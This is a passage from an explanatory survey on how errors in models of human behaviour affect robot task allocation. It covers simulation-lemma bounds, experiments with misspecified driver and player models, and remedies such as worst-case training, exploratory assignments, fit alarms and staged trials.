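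The original bound is too pessimistic, as Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, show. Its proof adds the same error again at every step, and over a long horizon this amounts to misplacing more than 100% of the probability. An L1 error of 0.1 moves only 5% of the probability at each step, so after t steps the true and modelled distributions still share at least 0.95^t of it. Using this overlap, Lobel and Parr derive the bound

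1/(1 − γ) − (1 − ε_R) / (1 − γ(1 − ε_T/2))

Suppose a worker on the production line earns 1 point per step but has a 5% chance at each step of an injury that permanently ends their output. The true value is 10.3, but a model that omits the injury gives 20. The error of 9.7 equals the upper bound, so a case like this proves that no smaller bound is possible.

Even this bound guarantees little when a policy is trained in a wrong model. The trained policy may look better in the model than it really is, and the best policy may look worse. Lobel and Parr's bound on the resulting loss is therefore twice as large, or 19.5 out of 20 in the example.

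Actual losses may be far smaller. The loss in the injury example is so large because the damage is permanent. If the worker instead had a 50% chance of returning at each step after the injury, the true value would be 18.3, and the same 5% omission would distort it by only 1.7. Many allocation errors are similarly mild, since a tired worker can rest. An error also does no harm if it doesn't change the assignment. For example, if the worker succeeds 85% of the time and the robot 60%, rating the worker at 70% makes no difference.

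The model's error may also be largest in a state that the team seldom reaches. A second version of the lemma, in the same survey, replaces the worst error with the model's average error on the recorded data and adds a term for how far the new policy departs from the one that produced the data. This version is often more informative, though the added term grows when the new policy divides the work in new ways.

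Both versions of the lemma assume that the model has the right states. In the recovery example, the model has no variable for the fatigue that lasts until the worker sleeps. Two workers with the same total fatigue can then recover at different speeds, so there is no single transition probability to compare with the model's. Finding an equation error like this requires experiments.

### Experiments with wrong human models

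Swamy and colleagues tested wrong models by changing the simulated driver in eight ways. For example, the driver might have blind spots, plan only one step ahead or panic when another car came close. They compared the neural network with an explicit model, which assumed that the driver weighs progress and comfort against the risk of a collision. The robot had to learn only the weights from data. With little data, the explicit model did better than the network even when its assumptions were false. With much more data, the network caught up in most cases but did not overtake it.

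The explicit model did well partly by luck. One simulated driver was aggressive and tried to stay ahead of the robot, but the model wrongly predicted that the driver would slow down. The robot therefore merged in front and got a higher reward than it did with the neural network. Because the robot planned only a short way ahead, a more accurate prediction would have made the merge look worse than it was over the whole journey, so the wrong prediction offset the short planning. Swamy and colleagues warn that wrong assumptions could combine badly with short planning in other settings. The result also depends on the reward function they chose, and a real passenger might object to cutting in on somebody who won't brake.

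In an earlier, easier task, the robot approached a driver from behind to make them move out of the way. Most wrong predictions still led to the right plan, because they also had the driver leaving the lane. Tests of allocators can have the same problem. If a robot is clearly better than every worker at a job, nearly any human model will produce the right assignment, so the test will be a poor check of the model.

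An allocator that learns workers' preferences from their choices also needs a model of how people choose. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) proved in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that a tiny error in such a model can lead to a very large mistake about what the person wants. But their example requires the person to deviate from the model at exactly the recorded actions, which is unlikely in practice. They also proved that the expected squared error in the inferred preferences is at most proportional to the error in the model if choices respond smoothly to rewards. This condition excludes, for example, a person who stops choosing an option as a reward rises and chooses it again as the reward rises further.

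Hong and colleagues then tested this on a spacecraft-landing game. Ten people played it, often crashing because they misjudged gravity, and a program learned to imitate them. Another program had to infer the landing pad's location from the imitated play. Its estimates improved steadily as its model of the player moved from near-perfect play towards the imitation, which supports working on better human models. However, the imitation pooled all ten people, so the experiment doesn't show what happens to one person who plays differently from the rest. It also measured errors in the inferred preferences, and the researchers note that in some environments a small error of this kind can cause a large loss.

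*Human irrationality* (2021) reports that assuming the wrong type of irrationality made inferences much worse than the irrationality itself did. In one example, a short-sighted person walks to a nearby reward because they don't look far enough ahead to consider a better one. A program that assumes the person is long-sighted concludes that the nearby reward must be almost as good. An allocator could make the same mistake about a worker who always takes the first job on a long list.

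*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) examines errors in a program's assumptions about which options a person had. In the worst case, the program infers nearly the opposite of what the person wants. Suppose a faulty screen offers a worker only lifting jobs, but the allocator's records show that welding was also available. Each time the worker accepts a job, the allocator raises its estimate of the worker's preference for lifting and assigns more of it. The paper also finds that some of these errors do much less harm than others, so a designer who is unsure about the options can choose the safer assumption.

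### Remedies and the errors they leave

No single remedy deals with all these errors, and some make one error less likely but another more likely. The table compares five remedies.

| Remedy | Wrong rates | Wrong equations | Underestimated workers | Reactions to the policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Varied simulated people | Helps within the range covered | Helps only if the equations vary too | Little help | Helps only if the simulated people react |
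| Worst-case training | Protects within the range, but wastes capacity | No protection from missing effects | Can exclude more of them | Little help |
| Exploratory assignments | Supply evidence | Supply evidence, but no better equation | Usually correct the estimate | Supply recent evidence |
| Alarms for poor fit | Find large errors quickly | Find those that show in the readings | Stay silent | Find some |
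| Staged trials | Find large errors | Miss slow effects | Find them only if everyone gets tasks | Find them once the policy is in control |

The evidence for using varied simulated people is strong, at least in small tasks. In a study by You and colleagues, a robot repaired devices with a person. They calculated 50 robot policies, each the best response to one pair of simulated people with fixed habits. When tested on the whole range of simulated people, these policies succeeded 3% of the time, compared with 87% for the policy planned for the most variety. The model of the person also had to be detailed enough to represent that variety. With a third as many internal states, success fell to 53%.

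If every simulated worker follows the same wrong recovery equation, training with a thousand different recovery rates still produces a policy that relies too much on long breaks. A designer can also vary the equations, for instance by giving half the workers some fatigue that lasts until they sleep, but this works only for effects that somebody has thought of.

Worst-case training optimises the policy for the least favourable person in a chosen range. If λ may lie anywhere from 0.05 to 0.15, the policy assigns everyone six units before a rest. Nobody in the range passes the limit of 0.60, but a worker with a λ of 0.10 could have done nine units, and one with a λ of 0.05 could have done eighteen. A worker outside the range, with a λ of 0.20, would be over the limit after five.

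Worst-case assumptions about fatigue protect workers, but they can exclude workers when applied to ability. Suppose a worker's success rate is known only to be between 70% and 90%, and the robot's is 75%. An allocator that plans for the worst case uses 70% for the worker and gives every task to the robot. The designer therefore has to apply worst-case assumptions to injury and exhaustion, but not to skill.

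Exploratory assignments directly correct underestimates of a worker's ability. Suppose the estimated success rate of 70% has the weight of ten earlier tasks. If the worker really succeeds 85% of the time, about six more tasks will typically raise the estimate above the robot's 75%. With one task in twenty set aside for exploration, this takes about 120 tasks. The six exploratory tasks lose only 0.3 successes in total, on average, if the original estimate was right, while every later task gains an average of 0.1 successes if it was wrong.

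People appear to tolerate exploratory assignments when little is at stake. In the LEGO experiment by Liu and colleagues, exploratory schedules had no significant effect on trust in the robot (p = 0.086) or on how difficult the work seemed (p = 0.22), but each task took only about two minutes. Exploration is better suited to learning about a person's skill than about their fatigue limit, because nobody should test that limit by deliberately exceeding it. Exploration also has to include the right action. The robot car of Swamy and colleagues needed to attempt one particular merge, and small random changes to its steering would probably never have produced it.

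A rule that spreads work among operators can also produce some evidence about how well they perform. The failure-recovery method of Genua and colleagues learns about operators only from the failures it assigns them, but it spreads the work by subtracting each operator's share of the total repair time from that operator's score. Suppose two operators usually finish in half the standard time, but the method rates one only a third as capable as the other. If all failures are equally urgent, the formula still gives the lower-rated operator more than a third of the repair time. If urgency varies, that operator tends to get the less urgent failures, so the method learns more slowly how they handle urgent ones. If the low rating is correct, the rule also sends some failures to an operator who can't fix them in time.

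An alarm compares the model's predictions with what happens. In the first example, the model predicts a fatigue of 0.18 after two units, but the true figure is 0.26. If readings have a typical error of 0.03 and the alarm sounds at a gap of 0.06, it will probably sound by then, long before the worker reaches the limit. Errors in predicted success rates take longer to detect. If the model predicts that a worker will succeed 85% of the time but the true rate is 70%, the worker will average 14 successes in 20 tasks. A worker with a true rate of 85% would have 14 or fewer successes about 7% of the time, so 20 tasks aren't enough to be sure the model is wrong.

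Such an alarm can miss an error in the equation if the model keeps updating its parameters, because each new fit removes most of the recent gap. Tracking the parameters as well can help reveal the error. In the recovery example, the fitted rate falls from 0.029 after ten minutes to 0.016 after forty. A worker's true recovery rate is unlikely to fall by almost half during one break, so the drop suggests that the equation is wrong.

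The allocator's response to an alarm matters as much as the alarm itself. The system in *Goal Inference Improves Objective and Perceived Performance in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2018) plans as if the person will follow the best joint plan. It tracks the person's movements and reallocates tasks when they head for a different one. *A Task Allocation Framework for Human Multi-Robot Collaborative Settings* likewise corrects an advance plan during the work. Replanning limits the damage from one wrong prediction, but if the human model stays the same, its predictions may soon be wrong again.

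BADDr, the Bayesian method described earlier, adjusts both the neural networks that serve as its candidate models and how much weight each one gets. Amato and Marsella report that it needs far fewer networks than a version that leaves them unchanged. Given enough observations, it can therefore move towards behaviour that none of its initial models predicted. Until then, using a cautious fixed rule or asking the worker is safer.

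No alarm will sound for the worker who gets no tasks, because there are no predictions to check. If the sensor's readings are too low by the same amount as the predictions, no alarm will sound even while a worker becomes exhausted.

In a staged trial, the policy first makes suggestions that a foreman can ignore. It then assigns light jobs that workers can refuse, and assigns heavier ones only if the earlier results are good. The first stage can reveal absurd assignments with little risk. It can't show how people react to the policy, because the foreman still decides and workers have nothing to gain by slowing down. Those reactions appear only in the later stages, when mistakes can hurt someone.

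Trials can also miss unusual workers and rare events. If one worker in twenty has an unusual pattern of fatigue, a trial with twenty people has a 36% chance of including none of them. After 300 shifts without an injury, the true rate could plausibly be as high as one injury per hundred shifts. The effects of lost practice may take months to appear, longer than most trials last. An employer can look for them by having people occasionally do the jobs robots have taken over and comparing their times with those from before the change.
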